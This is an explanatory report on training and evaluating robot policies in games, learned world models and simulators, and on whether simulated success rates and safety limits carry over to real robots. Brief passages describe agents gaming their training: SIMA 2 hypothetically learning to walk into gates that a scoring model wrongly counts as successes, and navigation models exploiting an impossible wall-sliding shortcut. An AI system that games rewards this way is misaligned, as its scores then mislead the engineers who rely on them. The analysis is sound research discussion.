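Gran Turismo Sophy, which Sony described in *Nature* in 2022, seems a good candidate for transfer to a real car. It drives in Gran Turismo Sport, a racing game with unusually careful physics, and in October 2021 a team of four Sophy cars beat four of the world's best players. It learned by reinforcement learning on more than 1,000 PlayStation 4 consoles. Ten times a second, its policy outputs one number for steering and one for accelerating or braking, and a real car could accept the same two commands.

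The policy's inputs are harder to reproduce. The game supplies the car's exact speed, the load and slip of its tyres, the edges of the track ahead and the positions of nearby cars. A real car could only estimate these imperfectly from its sensors.

The physics would also have to match very closely. On a flat bend of radius $r$, the highest speed at which the tyres hold is roughly

$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{\mu g r},$$

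where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. Suppose the game's tyres have a coefficient of 1.2 and the real ones 1.0. On a bend of radius 50 metres, the limit is 87 km/h in the game and 80 km/h on the road. A policy that has learned to take the bend at 86 km/h is excellent in the game, and on the road it slides off. Training for lap time pushes the policy towards the game's limit, so the best policies leave the smallest margin for such an error.

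Sophy's published races all took place in Gran Turismo, and Sony later added it to Gran Turismo 7 as an opponent for players. The drone Swift raced in the physical world, but it had trained in a simulator of that specific drone.

Games played with a keyboard are further from robotics. When a player holds down the key for walking forward, the game moves the character and animates its legs. The key press contains no information about how a robot should move its joints to take a step, so during the gameplay stage Shan and colleagues switched off the part of their model that learns continuous robot actions. The model learned those actions afterwards from robot demonstrations.

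An engineer could translate the forward key into a desired speed and pass it to a ready-made walking controller, like the one in the bowl experiment. This might work for navigation in open spaces, but there is no equally general controller that can open a jar in response to a single key press.

### SIMA 2 in generated worlds

Control policies can carry over between games that share an interface. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind agent, built on the company's Gemini model, that sees only the screen and acts through a keyboard and mouse. It trained in three research environments and seven commercial games, including No Man's Sky and Goat Simulator 3. It learned first mostly from recordings of people playing, then by reinforcement learning on tasks whose success a program could check.

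In these environments, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor and almost as often as experienced human players. The researchers also tested it in games it had not trained on and in photorealistic worlds from Genie 3, which generates environments from text descriptions. They measured success rates in two of the unfamiliar games and assessed the agent's performance in the Genie 3 worlds qualitatively.

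A realistic street looks very different from a cartoonish game, but SIMA 2 could use the same actions in both because Genie 3 also takes keyboard and mouse input. Its ability to follow a path through a generated street is therefore evidence about recognition and planning, and doesn't show whether it could control a robot's legs. The SIMA Team presents robotics as an eventual application.

SIMA 2 can also practise without human examples. One Gemini model proposes tasks, the agent attempts them, another Gemini model scores the attempts, and the agent trains on the results. Genie 3 could supply an unlimited variety of places to practise, but no part of this loop measures anything physical. If Genie 3 generates a gate that swings open whenever the agent walks into it, and the scoring model counts this as a success, the agent will learn to walk into gates, and more practice will strengthen the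 habit.

### DreamDojo

Nvidia trained DreamDojo, a world model for robots, on videos of people. Gao, Liang and colleagues (2026) collected 44,711 hours of first-person video, almost all of it crowdsourced, of people doing everyday tasks at home, in shops, in factories and elsewhere. The collection contains far more kinds of action and far more places than any set of robot recordings, but most of it has no record of the forces or joint angles involved.

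The researchers filled this gap with latent actions, labels that a network works out from the video. One part of the network compares two consecutive frames and summarises the change in 32 numbers. A second part reconstructs the later frame from the earlier one and those numbers. Because there are so few numbers, they have to capture mainly the movement, such as a hand closing, rather than the appearance of the room. The researchers trained the world model on the videos, using these numbers in place of motor commands.

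In the next stage, the model trained on recordings from one particular robot, with its real motor commands. In The Decoder's *Nvidia's DreamDojo is an open source world model for robot training*, Nvidia's Jim Fan says the two stages separate how the world looks and behaves from how one robot moves. The human videos helped. In 62.5% of comparisons on unfamiliar scenes, volunteers judged the physics of the smaller DreamDojo model more correct than that of a model trained without them.

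The finished model can take the place of a simulator in the following way:

1. An engineer supplies a starting image from the robot's camera.
2. The policy chooses the next motor commands from that image.
3. DreamDojo generates the next few frames, showing the predicted result of those commands.
4. The policy receives the generated frames as if they came from the camera, and chooses again.

Nobody has to specify the shape, weight or friction of any object. A faster version of the model generates nearly 11 frames a second and can run for more than a minute.

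Gao and colleagues used this version to help a real robot pack fruit. Five versions of a policy, all trained on robot data, each proposed a movement. DreamDojo predicted the results, and a separate network picked the most promising movement for the robot to carry out. In one group of policies, this raised the success rate by 17% over the best single policy and nearly doubled it compared with choosing among the proposals at random. The test covered only ten arrangements of fruit, but it shows that predictions from a generated world can improve a real robot's actions.

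### Errors that a learned world adds

Unlike a conventional simulator, a learned world model can fail to preserve objects while they are hidden. The slower version of DreamDojo works from a single frame, so it cannot restore an object that was hidden in that frame. The faster version uses the last 12 frames, or a little over a second, so an object that stays hidden for longer may reappear changed.

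Success rates inside DreamDojo are often higher than on the real robot. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the model's difficulty in generating subtle failures. If the real gripper would just miss a pear but the model shows it closing on the fruit, a policy training in the model receives a reward for the miss and no signal to correct it. The same error could inflate scores when engineers use world models to evaluate finished policies, or hide unsafe behaviour when they look for it.

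The model also predicts uncommon actions poorly, such as slapping and fast waving. A policy that starts from random movements produces many uncommon actions, so it would begin learning where the predictions are least reliable. This problem is smaller for a policy that already works and needs only refinement.

DreamDojo also generates only one camera view, while many leading robot policies use several. Its output is video, which does not directly show force, so a gripper holding a glass firmly can look the same as one about to crack it.

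### Commercial projects

Several companies now sell games as training material for robots. FrenchWeb's *Les jeux vidéo vont-ils entraîner les robots de demain ?* reports that the British startup Worldmodeldata has raised €8 million to turn recorded play into data for AI laboratories. The article argues that such data is useful because a game engine calculates every mass, speed and collision, whereas an ordinary video of a turning car does not show how well its tyres grip. However, the engine's values are exact only for the game's simulated tyres, which may behave differently from real ones.

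Aaj Tak's Hindi news report *GTA 5 में कार चलाना और डेटा सेंटर का काम सीख रहे* describes Melty Gym, a platform that the startup Melty presented on 13 November 2026. The platform lets researchers load their own robot models into existing games and change the surroundings, goals and available actions. In the demonstration, humanoid robots in Grand Theft Auto V try to open a car door, sit down and drive through the city. Others work on server racks in a specially made data centre.

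The car door illustrates what such a platform would have to add. In the ordinary game, a player presses one key to get into a car, and the game plays an animation. A real humanoid robot has to find the handle, get its fingers behind it, pull hard enough to release the catch and keep its balance as the door swings towards it. Practice in the game would teach a robot those skills only if the software calculated the contact forces and the robot's balance realistically. Melty Gym was available for early research testing when Aaj Tak reported on it, and the company had not published results showing how reliably skills learned there carry over to real robots.

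## Studies that compare simulated scores with real ones

In the bowl experiment, the researchers could not tell from the simulated scores that two of their policies would fail every trial on the robot. To measure how far such scores can be trusted, researchers run a set of policies both in simulation and on hardware, then check whether the simulated scores predict the real ones. If they do, a team can compare its next policies mostly in simulation.

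Testing policies in simulation would save a lot of work with real robots. In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested eight robot-arm policies inside a learned world model, in 4,186 attempts of 30 seconds each. This took the equivalent of 100 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. One real arm could make the same attempts in about 35 hours, but someone would have to set up the scene before each one, and renting more chips is much easier than buying more arms.

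### Three measures of agreement

Suppose a study tests $N$ policies, and policy $i$ has success rate $S_i$ in simulation and $R_i$ on the robot. The usual measure of agreement is the Pearson correlation,

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (S_i-\bar S)(R_i-\bar R)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (S_i-\bar S)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)^2}},$$

where $\bar S$ and $\bar R$ are the averages over all policies. If the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, $r$ is 1, and if there is no linear relation it is 0. Any rising line will do, including one on which the two scores are far apart.

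Rank correlation, also called Spearman's $\rho$, applies the same formula to each policy's rank instead of its score. It is 1 if the policies rank in the same order in simulation and in reality, and −1 if the order is reversed.

Rank correlation treats all ranking mistakes alike, although confusing an 80% policy with a 79% one hardly matters. The mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV, takes the cost into account:

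$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \max_j \; |R_i-R_j| \cdot \mathbf{1}\big[(S_i<S_j)\neq(R_i<R_j)\big]$$

The MMRV is an average over all the policies tested. Each policy contributes the largest difference in real success rate between it and any policy that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it, or zero if there is none. Lower is better. Suppose three policies succeed 80%, 75% and 40% of the time on the robot. If the simulator swaps the top two, the MMRV is (5 + 5 + 0)/3, or about 3 percentage points, usually written 0.03. If it reverses the whole order, the MMRV is 0.38.

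### The first paired studies

Abhishek Kadian and colleagues compared simulated and real scores for robot navigation in *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2020). They scanned a laboratory in 3D, built a virtual copy and tested nine navigation models in both. With the simulator settings from a 2019 competition, the correlation between simulated and real success was only 0.18. In the simulator, a robot that hit a wall could slide along it, and the models had learned to take shortcuts this way that were impossible in the real laboratory. After the researchers adjusted the settings, the correlation rose to 0.84.

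SIMPLER (2024), by Xuanlin Li and colleagues, extended the approach to robot arms that handle objects. The researchers used system identification to make the simulated arms move like the real ones, and edited the simulator's images to look like the real scenes. They found that simulated and real rankings agreed well, and later studies adopted their MMRV measure.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later studies have tried the same test on very different simulators. In *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK*, Zbinden, Nelson and colleagues (2025) trained a world model on recordings of a surgical robot, because conventional simulators do not model soft tissue realistically. Google DeepMind has also tested its Gemini Robotics policies inside its video model Veo.

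*WorldComposer* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) keeps a conventional physics engine but generates the surroundings from panoramic photographs of real rooms. *H2RBench* (Xiao, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) also reconstructs real scenes and uses them to compare methods that teach robots from videos of people.

| Study | What it compared | Trials | Pearson $r$ | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeon and colleagues | 8 policies on varied tasks | 4,186 simulated in total | 0.989 | – |
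| Lu and colleagues | 4 policies, 3 tasks, 4 levels of novelty | 100 simulated and 20 real per setting | 0.91 | – |
| Xiao and colleagues | 4 training methods, 4 tasks | 90 simulated per method and task | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| Zbinden and colleagues | 3 policies, each half and fully trained, 4 tasks | 30 simulated and 10 real per policy and task | 0.72 | 0.13 |

Jeon and colleagues compared their simulated scores with the leaderboard of RoboArena, a benchmark in which evaluators test policies on real arms, instead of running real trials themselves. They found a rank correlation of 0.970. Xiao and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.85. For the surgical result in the table, people judged the generated videos. An automatic video classifier gave a similar correlation, 0.76.

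Two of these studies tested different policies in simulation and on the real robot. Xiao and colleagues trained one policy with simulated robot demonstrations and another with real ones. Lu and colleagues also trained separate policies, using 100 demonstrations per task in simulation and 50 on the robot. These two studies therefore show whether a training method that does well in simulation also does well in reality, but not whether a particular trained policy does.

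### Three simulators tested against the same robot

These studies each validate one simulator, usually the researchers' own. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three existing simulators, including SIMPLER. A VLA (vision-language-action) policy takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements.

The researchers ran five such policies on nine tabletop tasks. They also varied the conditions in four ways, by changing the lighting and image quality, the object layout, the wording of the instruction, or the object to be handled. Each policy made 20 simulated and five real attempts for every task and type of change, or 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real attempts in total. The table shows averages over the types of change.

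| Simulator | Pearson $r$ | Rank correlation | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.128 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.060 |
| REALM | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.030 |

SIMPLER did much worse here than its original study would suggest. A correlation applies only to the combination of simulator, policies and tasks it was measured on, so each new combination needs to be checked. Results can also vary a lot within one simulator. VLA-Arena's ranking of the five policies matched the real ranking exactly when the instructions changed, but the rank correlation was zero when the lighting and image quality changed.

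The researchers also compared why the policies failed in simulation and on the real robot. On the real robot, unfamiliar objects lowered every policy's scores the most, followed on average by changes of layout. REALM showed the same pattern. In VLA-Arena, layout changes lowered every policy's scores the most and unfamiliar objects had much less effect, so an engineer relying on it might work on the wrong weakness. SIMPLER had no test with unfamiliar objects.

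According to the paper, simulators that reproduce these weaknesses also rank policies better. That is plausible, but the evidence is only three data points, one for each simulator.

Training the policies briefly on data from REALM before testing them there raised the correlation from 0.79 to 0.88 and halved the MMRV. The likely reason is that unfamiliar images can make a policy fail in a simulator, regardless of how well it handles real objects. The researchers warn against too much of this training, because a policy may then memorise fixed movements, making its score a poor measure of how it copes with change.

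### How a high correlation can mislead

The choice of policies has a large effect on the correlation. Suppose three policies succeed 60%, 65% and 70% of the time on a robot, and a simulator gives them 70%, 65% and 60%. The scores are reversed, so $r$ is −1. Adding a fourth policy that fails every time in both places raises $r$ to 0.97, although the simulator is still useless for choosing among the first three, the only ones anyone would consider. The rank correlation is only 0.2, which is a good reason to report both correlations.

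Pooling easy and hard tasks has a similar effect. In Xiao and colleagues' simulations, the best method placed a mug on a plate 82% of the time but fitted a ring onto a peg only 35% of the time, and the other methods also did much worse on the peg task. If the peg task is also harder for the real robot, the pooled scores will correlate even if the simulated scores don't distinguish good methods from bad ones. Xiao and colleagues' MMRV of 0.06 is more informative, because they calculated it within each task and then averaged. Lu and colleagues' figure of 0.91 comes from pooling familiar and unfamiliar conditions, which also differ in difficulty.

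With few policies, a good ranking can also be due to luck. Five policies can be ranked in 120 orders, and 14 of these have a rank correlation of at least 0.7 with the true order. A simulator that ranked five policies at random would do that well about 12% of the time. The real ranking is also uncertain. In the comparison of three simulators, each policy had at most 45 real attempts per type of change. At a success rate near 50%, the standard error is about seven percentage points, enough to reverse the order of two similar policies.

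*RoboWorld* compared eight policies, so its result of 0.989 is unlikely to be luck, but the conditions were favourable. The world model had trained on the DROID recordings, which come from the same type of robot setup that RoboArena uses, and each generated attempt began with the first camera images from a real RoboArena trial.

Jeon and colleagues then tested the policies in unfamiliar scenes, which they made by using an image editor to turn laboratory pictures into spacecraft interiors, mine tunnels, operating rooms and five other settings. The correlation was still 0.970, and they conclude that the method could safely evaluate policies before deployment in such places.

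The evidence does not support that conclusion, because the real scores still came from the ordinary RoboArena leaderboard and no robot had worked in a mine. The result shows that the policies kept roughly the same order when the background changed in the world model. This comparison could not reveal whether real dust or darkness would change that order. The figure may even be high because these eight policies differ so much in ability that almost any reasonable test would rank them correctly.

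### A correct ranking with the wrong failure rates

Consider three policies with the following results.

| Policy | Simulated success | Real success | Simulated failures | Real failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 90% | 1 in 100 | 10 in 100 |
| B | 97% | 70% | 3 in 100 | 30 in 100 |
| C | 95% | 50% | 5 in 100 | 50 in 100 |

The points lie on a straight line, so the Pearson correlation is 1. The simulator also ranks the policies in the right order, so the rank correlation is 1 and the MMRV is 0. But every simulated failure rate is a tenth of the real one. An engineer who uses the simulator to choose policy A will choose correctly, but one who promises a customer that it will drop one cup in a hundred will be wrong, because it will drop about one in ten.

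The surgical study shows a milder version of this. Zbinden and colleagues found that their model overstated real success rates by an average of 14 percentage points. In some generated videos, the needle snapped into a gripper that was not properly lined up with it. A version of the model trained without recordings of failed attempts overstated success by 32.5 points. Its MMRV, which measures ranking errors, was 0.146, close to the full model's 0.129, so a team that looked only at the rankings would barely have noticed the difference.

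Averages can also conceal errors in opposite directions. Lu and colleagues list every success rate behind their correlation, including those of SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model. In unfamiliar scenes with unfamiliar objects, its average over three tasks was 41% in simulation and 45% on the robot, which looks like excellent agreement. The separate tasks look quite different:

| Task | SmolVLA in simulation | SmolVLA on the robot |
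|---|---|---|
| Setting out tableware | 40% | 55% |
| Opening a microwave | 44% | 75% |
| Folding cloth | 38% | 5% |

Some of this difference may come from training separately for simulation and for the robot, and 20 real trials per task leave considerable uncertainty. But if the true success rate were 38%, only one success in 20 trials would be very unlikely.

In the same study, the four policies' average scores over the tasks put them in the same order in simulation and reality at every level of novelty, apart from one tie in simulation. The comparison of three simulators offers similar evidence from within REALM, where replacing a banana with one of five other objects, including corn and a carrot, changed the policies' success rates but not their order.

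A simulator can rank policies correctly even when its scores are wrong, because many of its errors affect all the policies in much the same way. If simulated grippers hold objects a little too well, every policy scores too high, but the best one usually still ranks first. A paired study can therefore justify choosing one policy over another if both resemble the policies it tested and will do similar tasks, but it cannot justify a claim about how often the chosen policy will fail.

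### Correcting simulated runs with real ones

To estimate a policy's real success rate, engineers need real trials, but simulation can make those trials go further. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, adapted a statistical method called prediction-powered inference for this purpose. In its simplest form it works as follows:

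1. Draw a random sample of the scenes the robot will face, and build a simulated copy of each.
2. Run the policy on the robot and in simulation for these $n$ scenes. Call the real scores $Y_i$ and the simulated ones $f_i$.
3. Run the policy in simulation only for a much larger number $N$ of similar scenes.
4. Add the average difference from the paired runs to the average of the simulation-only runs:

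$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-f_i)$$

The researchers tried this with a policy trained only to put a tomato on a plate, which they tested on about 120 other objects. They gave partial credit for a successful grasp. In the paired runs, the policy's score averaged 0.246 on the robot and 0.188 in simulation, so the simulated average was 0.058 too low. Adding this difference to the simulation-only average of 0.174 gives a corrected estimate of 0.232.

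This correction removes the simulator's average error, whatever its cause. The remaining question is whether the answer is more precise than the real trials would have given alone. The variance of the estimate is roughly

$$\frac{\text{Var}(Y-f)}{n} + \frac{\text{Var}(f)}{N}.$$

More simulation shrinks the second term towards zero but doesn't change the first. Simulation therefore helps only if the difference between real and simulated scores varies less from scene to scene than the real scores do. If the two sets of scores vary equally, their correlation must be above 0.5.

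That correlation compares one policy's scores scene by scene, whereas those in the paired studies, such as the 0.989 in *RoboWorld*, compare the overall scores of different policies. A simulator can rank policies perfectly without being able to predict which scenes a given policy will fail in. Badithela and colleagues call such predictions extremely challenging, partly because the real robot can succeed and then fail from the same starting position. They improved the match between simulated and real results by averaging many simulated runs with slightly shifted starting positions.

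Each test of the method used 60 paired scores. The last two rows of the table are for π0, with objects placed in four or three possible starting positions.

| Policy | Average real score | Scene-by-scene correlation | Var(Y) | Var(Y − f) | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| π0, four positions | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
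| π0, three positions | 0.98 | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

For the tomato policy, the variance fell by almost half, but the number of trials needed fell by less. This is because the method uses wider intervals to guarantee that they contain the true average at the chosen level of confidence, even with few trials. With 700 additional simulated scenes, the 90% confidence interval narrowed from 0.187 to 0.160. In the second experiment, the most efficient version of the method stopped improving after about 5,000 simulated runs, although the researchers went up to 50,000. Beyond 5,000, only more real trials or a better simulator would have helped.

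The failure in the last row matters most for safety. The method worked well for policies that still failed often, but it did not help with the policy closest to being ready for use. With the difficult fourth position removed, that policy almost always succeeded on the robot. Its few imperfect scores did not occur in the scenes where it did badly in simulation, so subtracting the simulated scores only added noise. To reduce the number of real trials needed for such a reliable policy, a simulator would have to predict in which scenes its rare failures occur.

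The guarantee also covers only the kinds of scene the researchers sampled. Badithela and colleagues used mostly toy kitchen items and treated them as representative of the objects they cared about. Testing a robot that will handle wet glasses requires paired trials with wet glasses, and showing that it breaks them only very rarely may require a great many trials.

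## Whether safety limits met in simulation hold on hardware

A simulator that ranks policies correctly can still misestimate how often each one fails, and for a robot working near people the failure rate matters most. Engineers can train a policy to keep collisions or broken cups below a limit in simulation, but they still need to know whether it will stay below that limit on the real robot. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, say that policies trained only in simulation are often unsafe or unreliable on hardware.

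### A limit on expected cost

Researchers usually write a safety limit into the learning problem itself. Besides the reward, the environment returns a second number at each step, the cost, which might be 1 when an arm breaks a cup and 0 otherwise. The agent then has to solve a constrained decision problem:

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(\pi) \le d$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the expected return of the policy $\pi$, $C(\pi)$ is its expected total cost, and $d$ is the budget. If the budget is 0.01 and later costs count in full, the arm may break at most one cup per 100 episodes on average.

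If a penalty is part of the reward, other rewards can outweigh it. An agent that loses 10 points for breaking a cup but gains 11 for rushing will rush. With a budget that limits broken cups, extra speed can't make up for breaking too many.

One common training method maximises $J(\pi) - \kappa\,(C(\pi) - d)$, where $\kappa$ is the weight on cost. It raises $\kappa$ while the policy's cost $C(\pi)$ is above the limit $d$ and lowers it, as far as zero, while the cost is below the limit.

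The limit applies only to the average damage per episode. A limit of one unit allows a policy that bumps the table lightly every time, but it also allows one that does 100 units of damage in one episode out of 100 and none in the others. The best permitted policy also tends to reach the limit, because moving faster usually earns more reward and breaks more cups. If the simulator understates the damage even slightly, such a policy will exceed the limit on the real arm.

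### How small errors add up over an episode

A simple bound shows how accurate a simulator has to be for a failure rate to carry over to hardware. It uses total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The bound assumes that, for every state and action, the simulator's distribution over next states is within $\epsilon$ of the real one in total variation distance, and that the same policy runs from the same starting state in both.

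1. At the first step, one can pair the random outcomes in simulation and in reality so that they differ with probability at most $\epsilon$.
2. While the two runs match, the policy chooses the same actions in both, so the same reasoning applies to the next step.
3. After $H$ steps, the runs still match with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^H$.
4. An event such as dropping a cup can happen in one run and not the other only if the runs have stopped matching.

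For any event $E$ over $H$ steps, therefore,

$$|P_{\text{sim}}(E) - P_{\text{real}}(E)| \;\le\; 1-(1-\epsilon)^H \;\le\; H\epsilon.$$

An arm that makes ten decisions a second takes 100 steps in a ten-second attempt. If $\epsilon$ is 0.0001, $H\epsilon$ is 0.01, so a policy that drops the cup in 1 of 10,000 simulated attempts could drop it in as many as 101 of 10,000 real ones, or about 1 in 100. To be sure that the real rate was at most double the simulated one, engineers would need an $\epsilon$ of one in a million.

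This worst case would happen if, for example, the simulator left out a motor fault that occurs once in 10,000 steps and always makes the arm drop the cup. If the simulator is wrong only about where a cup comes to rest in the middle of the table, the real drop rate may be very close to the simulated one.

The simulation lemma, a related result about returns, goes back to Kearns and Singh in 2002. The version in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) depends only on the average error over the states and actions that the policy encounters in the simulator, so the simulator can be badly wrong about states the policy never reaches there. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) improved the lemma by showing that the possible error in the return grows less than proportionally with $\epsilon$. The same is true of the bound above, but the difference is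 negligible at such a small $\epsilon$, where $1-(1-\epsilon)^H$ is 0.00995 and proportional growth would give 0.01. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that further improvement has to come from better ways of training simulators, because tightening the mathematics further would help little.

Engineers rarely know $\epsilon$. To measure an error of 1 in 10,000 directly, they would have to put the arm in the same state tens of thousands of times, and repeat this for every other state. Total variation is also a very strict measure. If a simulated cup always stops exactly 10.0 centimetres from the table's edge and the real one always stops at 10.1, they have no outcome in common, so $\epsilon$ is 1 and the bound is useless.

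*Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (2023) avoids having to work with step-by-step errors by assuming that the real failure rate exceeds the simulated rate by at most some number $\alpha$. It then calculates how confident we can be that a limit based on simulated runs will hold on the real system. But the calculation takes $\alpha$ as given, and running more simulations can't determine its value.

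### Why averaging over simulators can understate cost

In *SPiDR* (2025), Yarden As, Chengrui Qu and colleagues studied safety limits under domain randomisation, in which engineers vary the simulator's settings during training. The natural way to add a limit is to require that unsafe behaviour, averaged across all the simulated versions, stays within it.

As with success rates, the average can hide rare failures. If a policy's safety cost is 0 in nine simulated versions of a car and 20 in the tenth, its average of 2 is well within a limit of 5, but on a real car that behaves like the tenth version, its safety cost will be four times the limit.

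All the versions can also share the same error. The paper proves this with a small example, shown here with an error of five percentage points. A robot chooses once between two actions and then stays forever in one of two states. In the first state, it receives a reward and a cost at every step, and in the second it receives neither.

| | Chance of the costly state in every simulator | Chance in reality |
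|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 55% | 60% |
| Action 2 | 50% | 55% |

Suppose the safety limit allows a 55% chance of reaching the unsafe state. Action 1 earns more reward and just meets the limit in every simulator, so training selects it, but the real robot exceeds the limit. Action 2 would have been safe. The researchers prove that such examples exist however small the error is, and that changing how often training uses each simulator does not help.

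They also derive an upper bound on the real cost:

$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[C_{\xi}(\pi)\big] + \frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\big[W_{\xi}(s,a)\big]$$

The first term is the average cost over simulators with different settings $\xi$, and the second is an allowance for their errors. $W_\xi$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the simulator's predicted next states would have to be moved to match the real ones. It is one millimetre for the cup that stops a millimetre too far from the edge. $L$ is the most that expected future cost can change per unit of distance between two states.

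If $\gamma$ is 0.99, the factor $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ is 99. Suppose that moving a car by a centimetre changes its expected future cost by at most 0.1, and that the simulator's prediction is off by 0.1 centimetres per step. The allowance is then 99 × 0.1 × 0.1, or about one unit of cost. The policy's cost in simulation would have to be at or below about 4 to guarantee that it meets a budget of 5 on the real car.

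### Penalising disagreement between simulators

Nobody can calculate $W_\xi$ from simulation alone, because it compares a simulator with reality. SPiDR uses disagreement among simulators in its place. At each training step, it tries the agent's action from the same state in $n$ simulators with different settings and measures how widely the resulting states spread. It then adds this spread to the cost:

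$$\tilde c(s,a) = c(s,a) + \lambda\, v(s,a), \qquad v(s,a) = \sum_j \text{Var}\big(s'_{1,j}, \dots, s'_{n,j}\big)$$

Here $s'_{i,j}$ is the $j$-th component of the next state in simulator $i$, such as a position or a speed, and $\lambda$ is the weight given to disagreement. The policy trains under the original budget with this higher cost, so it learns to avoid situations where the simulators disagree. A pole balanced upright is one example, because a slight difference in motor strength can decide which way it falls. In three simulated tasks, eight simulators per step were enough to keep the policy within its budget and added little to the training time.

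The researchers then tested the method on two real robots. A radio-controlled race car had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or leaving its area, and the penalty for a collision increased with the car's speed. A Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, had to follow speed commands, with a penalty of 1 for every step in which any joint came too close to the end of its range. Each policy had five trials on the car or ten on the Go1.

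Policies trained with ordinary domain randomisation met the limit in simulation but greatly exceeded it on both machines, while those trained with SPiDR met it on both. The added caution did not make the SPiDR policies worse at their tasks. The race car did better with SPiDR, because the ordinary policies often overshot the goal. The Go1 completed every trial without falling.

Simpler remedies did not work. In a simulated version of the race car task, As and colleagues widened the range of one throttle setting from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, and the policy trained with domain randomisation still broke the limit. They also tried training with a budget of zero, which reduced the cost on the real car but did not bring it within the original limit, partly because the training algorithm could not find a policy that met a zero budget even in simulation. A stricter budget also makes a policy equally cautious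 everywhere, including where the simulator is accurate.

### What the guarantee assumes

SPiDR provably keeps the real expected cost within the budget if the penalty is at least as large as the effect of the simulators' errors. The proof assumes that a small change in state changes the expected future cost only by a limited amount. That is reasonable for a car in open space, but harder to justify for a cup at the edge of a table, where a millimetre can decide whether it falls. The proof also requires that the real robot behave much like the mixture of simulated ones, and that some policy can meet the limit with the penalty included.

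The simulators must also disagree to some extent. If they all make the same wrong prediction with certainty, the spread is zero and so is the penalty. The paper's formula for the real error therefore has a separate term for how far reality lies from the whole set of simulators, and the size of that term can't be determined from their disagreement.

SPiDR coped with one large omission in a test between two simulators. The training simulator left out the forces between a car's tyres and the ground, while the second simulator included them. Of the four methods tested, only SPiDR met the limit in the second simulator. This is encouraging, but an omission would be harder to guard against if it mattered in situations where all the simulators agree.

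The weight $\lambda$ also has to be large enough, and simulation gives only a rough idea of how large that is. The researchers recommend starting with a large value on the real robot and lowering it until the measured cost is close to the budget. They note that the first deployment is safe if the starting value is high enough, and that later trials only improve performance. But this procedure uses real trials to choose the final policy, so the policy's good record on the robot can't be credited to simulation alone.

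The measured violations were also mild. The Go1's limit was set well short of the joints' physical stops, so exceeding it did not necessarily cause damage. Five or ten trials can show that a method greatly reduces a frequent violation, but they provide almost no evidence about accidents that happen once in thousands of runs.

### Other safety training that carried over

As with SPiDR, safety gains carried over to hardware in *OopsieVerse* (2026), which describes a simulator that tracks damage to objects during a task. The researchers trained policies with and without this damage information, then ran them on a real arm that had to shelve a cereal box or pour water. Each type of policy had 20 trials in total.

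| | Without damage information | With damage information |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the task | 14 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Completed it safely | 1 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Behaved unsafely | 15 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

The two types of policy completed the task about equally often, so success rates alone would not have shown the difference in safety. The policies received the objects' positions as numbers instead of inferring them from camera images, which removed a large source of error.

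*SafeLoop* (2026) reduces this source of error differently. One network sorts camera images into four risk categories. A second network, trained by reinforcement learning in simulation, uses these categories to decide when the arm should back up to an earlier safe position and try again. The researchers retrained the first network on labelled real images but moved the second to the robot unchanged, and the second never had to deal with the difference between simulated and real images. Over three tasks with 25 attempts each, hazards fell by about 78% and the success rate stayed about the same.

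### Looking for unsafe behaviour in generated video

Some dangers, such as a person's hand next to the object a robot is about to grab, are hard to build into a physics simulator and too risky to stage with a real robot. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) describes tests of such scenes in generated video. The researchers trained the video model Veo further on robot recordings so that it could generate what four cameras would see from a starting image and a series of planned arm positions.

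The first test of Veo's predictions used ordinary scenes. Eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot attempted five tasks across 80 combinations of scene and instruction. People scored each eight-second attempt as a success or a failure. Veo ranked the policies accurately but predicted lower success rates than the real robot achieved.

Engineers cannot assume that simulators generally err on the side of caution. *SO-101 Bench* (2026) compares simulated and real attempts by a small robot arm, and every policy scored 9 to 31 percentage points higher in simulation. One policy put an object in a bin in all nine simulated attempts but in only three of nine real ones. The paper attributes most of the trouble with bins to the real plastic bin, which was much lighter than the simulated one and easily pushed away.

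The Veo researchers next used an image editor to add a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to pick up. They then rebuilt the edited scenes physically to check Veo's predictions. For the best policy, Veo correctly predicted that the toys would affect success least and the unfamiliar object most. Across these conditions, the correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86. In the videos, many of the failures happened because the policy reached for a familiar object instead of the one it was told to pick up. For example, when told to pick up an unfamiliar pink brush, it reached for a banana.

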